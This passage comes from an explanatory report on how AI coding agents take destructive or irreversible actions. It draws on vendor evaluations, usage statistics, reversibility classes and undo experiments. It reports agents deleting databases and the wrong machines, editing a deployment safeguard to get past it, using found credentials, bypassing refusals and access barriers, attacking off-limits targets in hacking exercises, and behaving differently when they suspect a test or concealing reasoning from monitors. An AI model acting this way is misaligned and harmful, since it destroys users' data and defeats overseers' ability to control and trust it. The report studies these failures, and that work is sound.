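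The GPT-5.6 results fit that suspicion. OpenAI says it tested and released earlier models with extra cautious prompting, and trained GPT-5.6 to work without it. Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, scored 0.83, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. The drop could come from the missing instructions, the model, or both.

An agent can also avoid destroying anything by completing very little of its task. OpenAI therefore reports a combined score for completing a difficult task without overwriting data the agent should have left alone, and GPT-5.6 Sol matched its predecessor, GPT-5.5, at 0.44. If the combined score covers the same runs as the score for leaving data alone, GPT-5.5 completed the task correctly in only half of the runs in which it left the data alone, and Sol did so in 53% of them.

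GPT-5.3-Codex was good at leaving a user's edits alone during ordinary work, but it did poorly on a harder test, which required it to undo its own changes while preserving the user's. It scored 0.08, lower than the model before it. OpenAI then trained agents on this task too, rewarding them for telling their own work from the user's, and GPT-5.5 reached 0.57. That is a large improvement, but an agent that loses a user's edits in about four cleanups out of ten is still too unreliable to be given the task.

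### Anthropic's simulated systems and resumed sessions

Anthropic has tested its Claude models on simulated production systems, where the agent can do its task in a way that would cause damage on a real system. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a page in an independent wiki about Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 8.2% and Mythos Preview 0.8%.

Opus 4.6, the model that deleted PocketOS's volume, already had a failure rate two thirds lower than its predecessor's, so a customer who read the results before the deletion could reasonably have thought it much safer. Whether 8.2% is low depends on how often an agent faces situations like those in the test. If it faces 50 a year and each is independent, the chance of at least one failure in the year at that rate is 1 − 0.918⁵⁰, or almost 99%. At a failure rate of 0.8%, it is still about 33%. Real situations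 are probably less tempting than ones researchers devise to make a model fail, so these figures only illustrate the arithmetic.

According to the wiki page *Claude Code*, Anthropic's other test uses recorded sessions of real work inside the company in which a model had behaved destructively, for example by deleting files or killing jobs without permission. Anthropic cut each recording off just before the destructive action and had a model continue from there. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 in this test as well.

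Resuming a session reproduces the hours of work that led up to the mistake, which invented scenarios usually lack. By that point the agent may have tried several things that failed and have one obvious shortcut left. But every session in the collection ends where an earlier model went wrong, so the test would not show whether a new model that avoids those mistakes makes others.

Anthropic supplements the model's judgement with further constraints on the agent in Claude Code's auto mode. According to *Claude Code*, this mode substantially reduces the risk of reckless behaviour but doesn't eliminate it. OpenAI likewise runs Codex in a sandbox by default, though users can turn the sandbox off.

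### More persistent models

GPT-5.6 is the clearest evidence that new models are not always more careful than the ones before them, which weakens the argument that the remaining deletions are a passing problem. When OpenAI released the model, it reported that Sol went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, including by taking actions nobody had asked for. Users started losing files within days of the release.

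The finding came from a method OpenAI calls deployment simulation. OpenAI took real internal coding conversations, removed the last turn, and had both models regenerate it. Another model then rated the results for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

OpenAI said that the absolute rates were low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the highest rate in OpenAI's chart is 0.251% of coding tasks. At that rate, a company whose agents carry out 400 tasks a day would still see about one such action a day, though presumably most would not be deletions.

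One of OpenAI's examples is the agent that could not find the three virtual machines it was told to remove and removed three others instead. OpenAI says that the agent killed active processes on the substitute machines and forcibly removed working copies of projects. It later admitted that unsaved work on one machine might be lost, and it stopped only when the user objected. Failing to find the names gave the agent a strong reason to ask before acting, which makes this case worse than a mix-up, where an agent may have no reason to hesitate.

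OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish and a permissive reading of instructions, in which the agent assumes it may do anything that nobody has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited. It suspects that greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings is partly responsible, and has seen stronger effects when the instructions emphasise persistence. This is awkward for developers, because persistence is much of what customers pay for, and an agent that gives up at the first error message is safe but not very useful.

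In at least one of its evaluations, OpenAI also penalises an agent for asking for confirmation when the task is clear and no policy requires it. This is sensible, since people who receive many needless questions stop reading them. But it means training has to teach the agent when to ask, and a small error can lead it to annoy users with needless questions or delete their data without asking.

Anthropic reported a different kind of setback in its assessment of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards against misuse on Fable. The assessment rated the model's alignment slightly behind that of the older Mythos Preview, though ahead of most earlier Claude models. The model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's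 goals, and Anthropic's analyses of its internal activity indicated that it was "aware that these actions are transgressive" while it took them.

"Aware" may be too strong a word. Researchers can find patterns of activity in a model that tend to accompany wrongdoing, but such a pattern doesn't show that the model weighed up the matter as a person would. Still, if the finding is right, it suggests that recognition may not be enough, since in these cases the model apparently had the relevant information and went ahead.

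The same finding may help people who build monitors, because a signal inside the model could trigger a warning before the command runs. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic already uses monitors in production that are based on tools for translating internal activity into text. Anthropic's interpretability team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

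Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. Later that month, the model wiped the Supabase database. The incident does not contradict the card's finding, because a well-meaning agent can still give Prisma the wrong database address.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, did much better. OpenAI tested it in realistic office applications, on tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. Each task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of written instructions on when the agent must get the user's approval. Users get the policy by default.

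| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| All outcomes together | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

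Astra destroyed nothing in these tests, and neither did the older Sol once it had the written policy, so for deletions a page of instructions was as effective as a new generation of training. Astra without the policy did slightly better than Sol with it on unauthorised transactions, and far better on messages.

The zero for destructive actions also leaves out much of what can't be undone. A company can often restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't make outsiders forget a confidential document, so a developer who measures only deletions will miss the errors that backups help with least. Astra still sent data where it shouldn't in 4.5% of these deliberately difficult tests, and having the policy made no real difference.

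OpenAI also repeated the deployment simulation on 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, about one for every 1,600 tasks, while Sol received 73. Neither model received a flag at severity 4, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. The tasks came from OpenAI's own employees, whose work may differ from that of a small firm that keeps its database password in a settings file.

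Some of the 34 cases show how hard it is to say what an agent should have recognised. In one, a user asked Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them directly from an unreviewed branch. A safeguard allowed production releases only from the main branch, so Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception and tried to deploy. The user had asked for that release, and many engineers would have done the same in an emergency. But the safeguard existed for such emergencies, and Astra made the exception without asking. The case also shows that an enforced limit offers little protection if the agent can edit the file that contains it.

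In another case, the user wanted to know why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra took the service's secret token from its settings and used it to read Slack messages. Astra was flagged for searching for credentials more often than Sol was. OpenAI would presumably have liked this kind of behaviour to decline, since the PocketOS deletion began with an agent finding a token it had no reason to use.

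### Whether caution carries over to new situations

A developer can train an agent on thousands of situations, but a customer's system will differ from all of them. The view that agents must recognise what cannot be undone therefore depends on generalisation, meaning that what an agent learns in one setting affects its behaviour in others.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) experimented with this in *Teaching Claude Why* by training older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite unlike taking action. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results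 of separate audits.

That last result is a concern for anyone who trains agents on simulated accidents. OpenAI's simulated user seems to provide training on cases close to the test, and GPT-5.3-Codex's poor record when undoing its own work is what one would expect if that training had not generalised. The comparison is loose, because Kutasov and colleagues studied ethical dilemmas and different models, but it suggests that an agent may learn more from understanding why people mind losing their work than from many more examples of conflicting edits.

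Lindsey is less optimistic, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found that some training failed to carry over, but Lindsey's account suggests that their best results are hard to reproduce across everything a model does.

OpenAI has some evidence on the other side from two tests. It built them after it had finished training Astra, so the model can't have been trained on them. In the first test, a safety check had just refused a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In the second, the agent met a barrier such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%.

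A third test used the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark, with an easier target planted in a neighbouring system that wasn't part of the task. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, but Astra left it alone. OpenAI had punished cheating and unauthorised actions during training but hadn't built any exercises around planted targets, so the result is some evidence that the training also works in situations it didn't cover. OpenAI warns that the test covers only two planted services and gives limited evidence about other tasks.

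In the same system card, OpenAI summarises less encouraging tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. In a subset of runs likely to produce such attacks, Astra always considered the limits of the exercise in its reasoning, but often exceeded them anyway.

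Adding one restriction reduced the attacks from 12% to 0.4%, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that a model will "just know" what is off limits. This helps people who write specifications, but only if they can think of the restriction beforehand. The developers began their case by observing that nobody can think of every restriction.

In each of these tests, the agent also meets a refusal, a warning or a target that clearly belongs to somebody else. Most of the real deletions involved no such signal, so an agent that has learned to respect every warning can still destroy a database. Matt Shumer's agent met no barrier when it deleted the home folder, and Bruno Lemos's agent ran an ordinary test cleanup.

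### When a model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently if it detects that researchers are testing it. Developers mostly train and test for caution in situations they have built themselves, and these can be recognisable from signs such as a dangerous command that is suspiciously easy to run or a company nobody has heard of. A model could learn to be careful when those signs are present without becoming much more careful elsewhere.

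The effect on a test result is easy to calculate. Let s be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test, c its failure rate in those runs, and u its failure rate in the others. The overall failure rate is

s × c + (1 − s) × u

Suppose that during testing the model suspects a test half the time, never fails when it suspects one, and fails 8% of the time when it doesn't. The developer will measure a failure rate of 4%. If the model suspects a test in only 1% of its work for customers, it will fail 7.9% of the time there, almost twice the measured rate.

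Models' suspicion that they are being tested is common enough to matter. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI reports that Apollo therefore thinks the low rates of misbehaviour it measured provide little evidence about Astra's alignment either way. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks and Sol in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original conversations, which several models had produced.

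OpenAI checked whether test awareness explained Astra's better results by excluding every task in which either model had mentioned a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. The gap should have narrowed if test awareness explained the difference, so this is the best evidence so far that the improvement is real.

The check depends on the model writing down its suspicions. OpenAI also found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it, so some suspicions may go unrecorded. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a similar limitation, that models may notice evaluations more often than the company believes.

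Monitors can catch deletions more easily than subtler misconduct. According to OpenAI, highly destructive actions are usually incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without reading the model's reasoning. But a monitor that reviews the session afterwards can only report the loss, so the check has to happen before the command runs.

A model can also become less careful when it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI notes that a model may behave carelessly because it mistakenly believes it is in a toy environment, where nothing it breaks is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models, including an early version of Opus 4.6, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration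 error had connected the models to the internet.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That seems right about the hacking, but the underlying mistake of taking a real system for a test copy is much more ordinary, because programmers constantly tell agents they are working on a test copy and are sometimes wrong. The PocketOS agent said afterwards that it had guessed its deletion would affect only staging. Even a cautiously trained agent in that position needs to check which system it is connected to before it deletes anything.

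## How often agents act irreversibly, and how far recovery works

The three views disagree partly about a factual question: how many of an agent's actions are final. If very few are, a person can check each of them, and engineers can make most of the others recoverable. If many are, checking them all would take too long, and undo protects much less than programmers are used to. It also matters whether actions that look reversible really are.

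### Irreversible actions in a million tool calls

The most direct measurement comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which counts tool calls. A tool call is a single request by an agent to do something outside the conversation, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 calls from its public API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude. Claude then classified each call based on its content and the instructions and conversation that led up to it.

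Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Claude also scored the calls for risk on a scale from 1 to 10. Deploying fixes to production web applications averaged 3.6, which put it among the riskier groups.

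Among the weaknesses Anthropic lists is that the study covers only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the calls, so they could check Claude's labels only against internal data. Those checks showed that the labels sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true level is probably lower. Claude also could not distinguish real work from tests. If an agent ordered a financial trade, for example, Anthropic could not know whether the trade took place.

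Sampling individual calls also gives more weight to agents that make many of them. A coding agent that edits files 300 times and then emails one customer adds 300 harmless calls to the total and only one irreversible call. The share of tasks with at least one irreversible action is therefore probably well above 0.8%.

A more serious problem is that the conversation often doesn't show whether an action can be undone, as with the routine-looking test cleanup that emptied Bruno Lemos's live database. So the 0.8% is probably a better count of actions that are irreversible by nature, like sending an email, than of ordinary actions that turn out to be irreversible because something went wrong.

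### What a small share adds up to

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls a day for 250 working days. At 0.8%, 2,000 of its 250,000 calls are irreversible. If it gets one irreversible action in 1,000 wrong, the expected number of irreversible errors is 2,000 × 0.001 = 2. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

The error rate is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Irreversible actions the agent gets wrong | Expected errors in a year | Chance of at least one |
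|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 | 2% |

The calculation assumes that nobody catches the errors in time, that each error is independent of the others, and that the agent's work resembles the average in Anthropic's sample. The 0.8% figure may be too high for a coding agent that never contacts customers.

The least realistic assumption is that errors are independent. An agent that misunderstands who should receive an email will probably send the whole batch to the wrong people. If the 2,000 actions come in 200 batches of ten, and the agent gets one batch in 1,000 wrong, the expected number of errors is still two, but the chance of having any falls to 18%. Most companies would have a year without errors and might conclude that their agent was safe, while the rest would have at least one batch of ten errors.

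The calculation also counts every error equally, however much harm it does. Most errors would be minor, such as a message telling one customer the wrong delivery date, but the deletion of PocketOS's database would also count as one error.

### What went wrong in real sessions

Nobody has measured the error rate for irreversible actions. The closest evidence comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which examined 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 software projects. The study used a language model to find places where a developer objected to the agent's actions and to label the damage.

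Of the 16,118 episodes found, 90.50% only created extra work for the developer or reduced their trust. Another 8.44% caused system damage that was easy to reverse. The damage was hard to reverse in 11 episodes (0.07%), or about one for every 1,900 sessions. In one of these, an agent finalised a release without confirmation. In another, an agent rewrote a project's Git history and deleted uncommitted work.

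Five of the 11 affected something outside the project, compared with about 3% of the easily reversed cases. This fits the argument that the stakes depend on what an agent can access. Command-line agents also did a larger share of their damage outside the project than agents in code editors (7.8% versus 1.6%).

The figure of 11 is very uncertain. When Tang and colleagues compared the severity labels with experts' judgements on 100 episodes, only 64% matched. If 0.5% of the remaining episodes belonged in the hard-to-reverse group, the total would rise to about 90. The sessions also came from developers who shared their logs, so private company projects, where many production databases presumably are, were underrepresented. The count would also miss data loss that developers didn't notice, because they wouldn't have objected to it.

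Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, started with 16,586 user reports from the public issue trackers of AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures. They rated 326 of these (60%) as high or critical severity, and 170 involved data loss.

People rarely report errors they undid in seconds, so the 60% doesn't measure how often agents do serious harm. The ratings are also somewhat loose. Al Hasan and Biswas define "critical" as immediate, irreversible harm, but one of their examples is the deletion of 3,000 lines of working code, which Git could restore if someone had committed them.

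In the other example, a developer asked an agent to set up a database for development work, and the agent chose an enterprise version costing $375 a month. The developer found out six months later from a bill for $2,400, whereas the right setup would have cost about $30. Cancelling the database on the first day would have limited the loss to a few dollars, so most of it came from the delay.

### From approving to interrupting

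The number of errors that become final also depends on how closely people watch the agent. If someone caught half the errors in the calculation above in time, the chance of at least one becoming final in a year would fall from 86% to 63%.

Anthropic found that people using Claude Code approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step.

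That is sensible for work on a Git branch, where a late interruption does little harm, but it works poorly for irreversible actions. The deletions at GitLab and PocketOS took seconds. People may not be watching during the longest turns. Half of all turns last under about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes.

The agent may also stop by itself. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. It most often stops to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops are to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The study doesn't show whether it asks more often before irreversible actions.

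On the public API, some form of human involvement appears in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic argues against rules that would make people approve every action, because they would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. That seems right if a person would have to approve 1,000 calls a day. But if only 0.8% of those calls are irreversible, the person would need to approve just eight, provided that software could identify them.

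### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* proposes identifying irreversible actions by sorting tools into five classes and having a program look up the class of each call before it runs. The paper includes a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy | Tools in the registry |
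|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent has changed | Act | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved beforehand | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
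| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Never act without explicit authorisation | 115 (21.5%) |

An action belongs in R1 only if the earlier state was recorded in full, whoever took the action can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

PocketOS's deletion failed the second condition because only Railway could restore the copy it had. The shop's database error failed the third. Engineers could correct the record that marked the lamp order as unpaid, but the payment company had already charged the customer again because of it.

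R3 is a useful addition to the usual three kinds of action because it covers deletions like PocketOS's, where the data can be recovered, but not by the person who lost it.

*Revisable by Design* has four classes of action, with none between compensable and irreversible, so such a deletion would have to go in one of those two. Its class for harmless actions is called "idempotent", which is confusing because an action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Both reading a file and deleting one fit that definition.

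The two papers also classify email differently. *Revisable by Design* counts a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction. *Can You Undo It?* puts anything deliberately sent to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards. Anthropic's study also treats an email to a customer as irreversible, so its 0.8% would presumably be smaller under the definition in *Revisable by Design*.

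### Why 21.5% of tools can mean 0.8% of calls

Irreversible actions appear far more common in the registry than in Anthropic's findings because the registry lists the tools an agent could use, while Anthropic counted how often agents used them.

Suppose the shop's agent has five tools, for reading files, searching them, editing them, running tests and emailing customers. Only the email tool is in R4, so 20% of its tools are irreversible. If the agent makes 1,000 calls and eight of them send emails, 0.8% of its calls are irreversible.

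The registry also assigns each tool the class of its most serious effect, unless a rule identifies a milder use. A tool that can run any database command may count as irreversible even if an agent mostly uses it to look things up. The classes are draft judgements about a chosen set of tools, and *Can You Undo It?* warns against reading them as measures of how often agents take each kind of action.

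Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, catalogued 177,436 MCP tools for the UK's AI Security Institute. Tools that change something, such as by editing files or sending emails, made up 36.0% of the catalogue but 64.8% of downloads. Their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% in the 16 months to February 2026. Downloads don't measure calls, because a developer may download a tool once and call it thousands of times. But if the share of calls going to these tools has also grown, the share of irreversible calls may have risen since Anthropic's study.

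Stein found that general-purpose tools, which can control a browser or run any code, made up 14.3% of the catalogue and 45.4% of downloads. One such tool can read a file or erase a disk, so its class has to depend on the command.

Confusing tools with calls also weakens a result in *Revisable by Design*. The paper defines a task's reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of available tools that either change nothing or can be exactly undone. It concludes that if an agent takes n actions, at least (1 − ρ)n of them should be expected to have effects that could not be exactly undone if the user changed the request. For the shop's agent, ρ is 0.8, so the formula predicts at least 200 such actions in 1,000 calls, but the agent took eight. The formula works only if the agent spreads its calls evenly over its tools.

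The paper's broader argument doesn't depend on the formula. Once an agent has mistakenly sent an email or settled a payment, a better planner can't make the error easier to correct. Only different tools or a different order of steps could have done that.

Knowing the classes doesn't yet bring approvals down to eight a day. *Can You Undo It?* applied its classifier to recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs, which contained 8,761 calls. Its default policy, which asks about R2, R3 and R4 and adds a check on data leaving the system, would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or on about 22% of calls. A much simpler rule that asks before every change would have asked 1,895 times, so the finer classes didn't reduce approvals in this test. Coding agents might need fewer approvals, because many of the recorded agents served airline, retail and telephone customers, and changing a booking or an account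 is often part of that job.

### Restoring the old state can erase later work

The same paper tested whether actions that look reversible really are. In the first experiment, an agent edited a file and the system then tried to undo the edit. The difficult cases were those in which someone else had changed the file between the edit and the undo.

Suppose an agent rewrites the returns policy on the shop's help page at 10:00. At 10:30 a colleague adds the holiday opening hours further down, and at 11:00 the manager asks for the old returns policy back. Restoring the copy saved just before the agent's edit brings back the old policy, but it also deletes the opening hours. A check that compares the page with the saved copy would still pass, because the two match exactly.

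*Can You Undo It?* compared this method with two others. One restores the saved copy only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The other, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only the agent's changes.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
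|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edited the same line | Colleague's work erased | File left alone | File left alone |

The researchers got the same results with all four versions of the file they tried. When the system leaves the file alone, the agent's error remains until a person fixes it, so recovery isn't automatic. That is still usually better than silently deleting a colleague's work.

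Git has a similar problem. Moving a branch back one commit, or saved version, normally undoes an agent's latest commit. But if a contributor has committed something since, this removes the contributor's commit from the branch and leaves the agent's in place. In the tests, the contributor's file survived on disk, so the work was not lost. In another test, the agent committed while a merge of two branches was under way. Undoing the commit restored the files but not Git's record of the unfinished merge.

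In tests with SQLite, a small database program, dropping a table that an agent had created usually restored the database. If somebody had since added a row to the table, dropping it erased that row too, even though the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. For changes to existing rows, the ordinary rollback command did nothing because the tool had already made each change final. Saving a row's old value beforehand worked better, because the system could restore it without disturbing later changes to other rows, as long as nobody had changed that row since.

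These results support the view that engineers can make live systems reversible, but they also show that a backup and an undo command are not enough. The system has to track what the agent changed and what other people have done since. The busier a live system is, the sooner someone will build on the agent's mistake, and the harder it becomes to undo the mistake without disturbing that later work, even with soft deletes and compensating transactions.

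Recovery sometimes depends on details that an agent is unlikely to consider. The researchers closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text in plain text boxes, while Safari did not. None of the three restored text in a rich-text editor.

All these tests used small, invented examples chosen because they might expose problems, so they can't show how often recovery fails in practice. The changes happened one after another, so the tests also don't cover two people writing at the same moment. Still, one example is enough to show that returning to the old state is different from undoing the agent's mistake.

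### Disagreement about what counts as restorable

The classes are also uncertain. *Can You Undo It?* reports that one author reviewed 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of these ratings (50.7%) matched the registry. The reviewer chose a more serious class for 67 tools and a less serious one for six. An AI system had proposed most of the ratings and the reviewer approved them in batches, so this was not an independent check. The paper doesn't treat it as a measure of accuracy.

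The 50.7% match rate overstates the disagreement because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool in the registry, where disagreement was common, but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, where it was rare. Weighting the results by the number of tools in each class raises the match rate to roughly 74%.

The disagreement about R1 is the most worrying because R1 is the only class in which the suggested policy lets an agent change something first and tell people afterwards. The reviewer accepted 30 of the 34 R4 ratings in the sample but only one of the 31 R1 ratings, and moved the other 30 to more serious classes, including five to R4. Many differences depended on whether an outsider might have seen the change, or on who could carry out the recovery. If the reviewer is right, a company following the policy would let agents make many changes that it could not fully undo.

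### How well recovery has been tested

An agent that can undo its work may still end up with a worse result than if it had done the right thing from the start. *Revisable by Design* tested this by having users change their requests partway through a task. In one case, an agent was planning an indoor dinner when the user decided on an outdoor barbecue. A separate language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

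| How the agent responded | Average quality | Steps thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the change | 1.99 | 0 |
| Continued without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Undid its work back to the first conflicting step | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undid everything and started again | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Knew the final request from the beginning | 3.79 | 0 |

Going back only as far as necessary worked about as well as a full restart and threw away far less work. But agents using either method did clearly worse than an agent that had the right request from the beginning. Recovery would probably be harder on a live system, because the tools here were simulated and no real customer or colleague could interfere with an undo.

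Much research on long-running agents doesn't address recovery. The survey *Always-On Agents* found that 269 of 435 works dealt with retrieving stored information, while only 27 dealt with rollback. None reported how often recovery from corrupted state succeeded or what resources it required. The survey searched specifically for work on rollback and related subjects, so gaps in the search are unlikely to explain the imbalance.

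The exact count is less reliable, because when a second person checked 236 of the works, the two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as offering rollback. The count also combines restoring an agent's own memory, compensating for a half-finished job and undoing effects on the outside world. According to the survey, the last is the most important and is rarer than the total suggests.

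According to the survey, coding agents work on files under version control but don't connect their own memory to it. If the shop's engineers reverse the release that dropped the delivery notes column, the agent may still have a note that the column is gone. Unless somebody corrects the note, the agent may remove the column again the next time it tidies the database.

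## Vulnerabilities and malicious packages that a revert does not undo

A security flaw can go unnoticed for months because, unlike a missing database, it doesn't stop the software from working. Suppose the shop's agent builds a page where customers look up their orders, with the order number in the page's web address. The agent leaves out a check that the order belongs to the person viewing it, so anyone who changes the number can read a stranger's name, home address and purchases. The page passes its tests because they check only that customers can see their own orders.

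The correction only prevents further copying, although the error looks reversible because fixing it takes one line of code. If somebody went through the order numbers in March and the shop fixes the page in June, that person still has the addresses. No change to the shop's systems can take them back, and *Can You Undo It?* puts data sent to outsiders in its most severe class.

A leaked password or API key is easier to deal with than a customer's leaked medical history because the shop can replace it, which engineers call rotating it. The stolen copy then stops working, so the leak is compensable if the shop acts before anyone uses the copy. If an agent saves a password in a public Git project and then reverts the change, the password disappears from the current files but stays in the project's history, where anyone can still read it.

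### The three parts of exposure time

Exposure time is the time between a flaw or bad package going live and its removal from every affected system. It is the sum of three periods:

exposure time = discovery + patch + adoption

Discovery lasts until someone who will act on the flaw notices it, the patch period until a corrected version exists, and adoption until every affected system runs that version. The shop runs the only copy of its order page, so adoption takes minutes. For software that other people install, adoption can be the longest of the three because each of them has to update.

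A flaw in Nx, a tool that programmers use to build and test large projects, shows why the last period matters. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* reports that a change at 16:31 on 21 August 2025 added insecure settings to the automated processes in Nx's code repository. A security researcher tweeted about the flaw at 22:48, so discovery took a little over six hours. The Nx team tried to revert the change at 15:45 the next day, about 17 hours after the tweet.

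The team responded quickly, but the insecure settings remained accessible after the revert. On 24 August at 16:50, about 49 hours after the attempted fix, an attacker exploited them to target the token Nx used to publish its software.

Exposure time is how long attackers could have exploited a flaw, so it doesn't measure the harm done. A flaw that nobody exploits does no damage even if it stays open for five years, and an attacker may need only an hour to copy a customer database.

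### Flaws in agent-written code on realistic tasks

In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built SusVibes, one of the more realistic security tests, by searching open-source projects for features that a programmer had written insecurely and somebody had later fixed. They removed each feature and asked an agent to write it again, with a general reminder about security but no mention of the particular risk. One set of tests checked whether the new code worked, and another checked whether it contained the old flaw.

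The agent that produced the most working code, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, succeeded on 57.0% of the 186 tasks. Only 11.8% of its solutions both worked and passed the security tests, so about four in five of the working ones were insecure. Telling the agent which type of flaw to avoid raised the 11.8% only to 15.1% and slightly reduced the number of solutions that worked.

One of the tasks was to write a password check for Django, a popular framework for building websites. The agent's version gave the right answers, but it responded faster for some usernames than for others, which an outsider could use to work out which ones existed. An ordinary test wouldn't catch this because it checks the answers but not how long they take.

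Zhao and colleagues chose these features because a person had gotten each one wrong the first time. We can therefore tell from the scores that agents often repeat mistakes people have made, but not whether agents make more of them than people do.

Endor Labs, which sells security tools for code, has run newer models on an extended version of the test. The first three rows below come from its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and the others from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*.

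| Agent and model | Code works | Code works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 36% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

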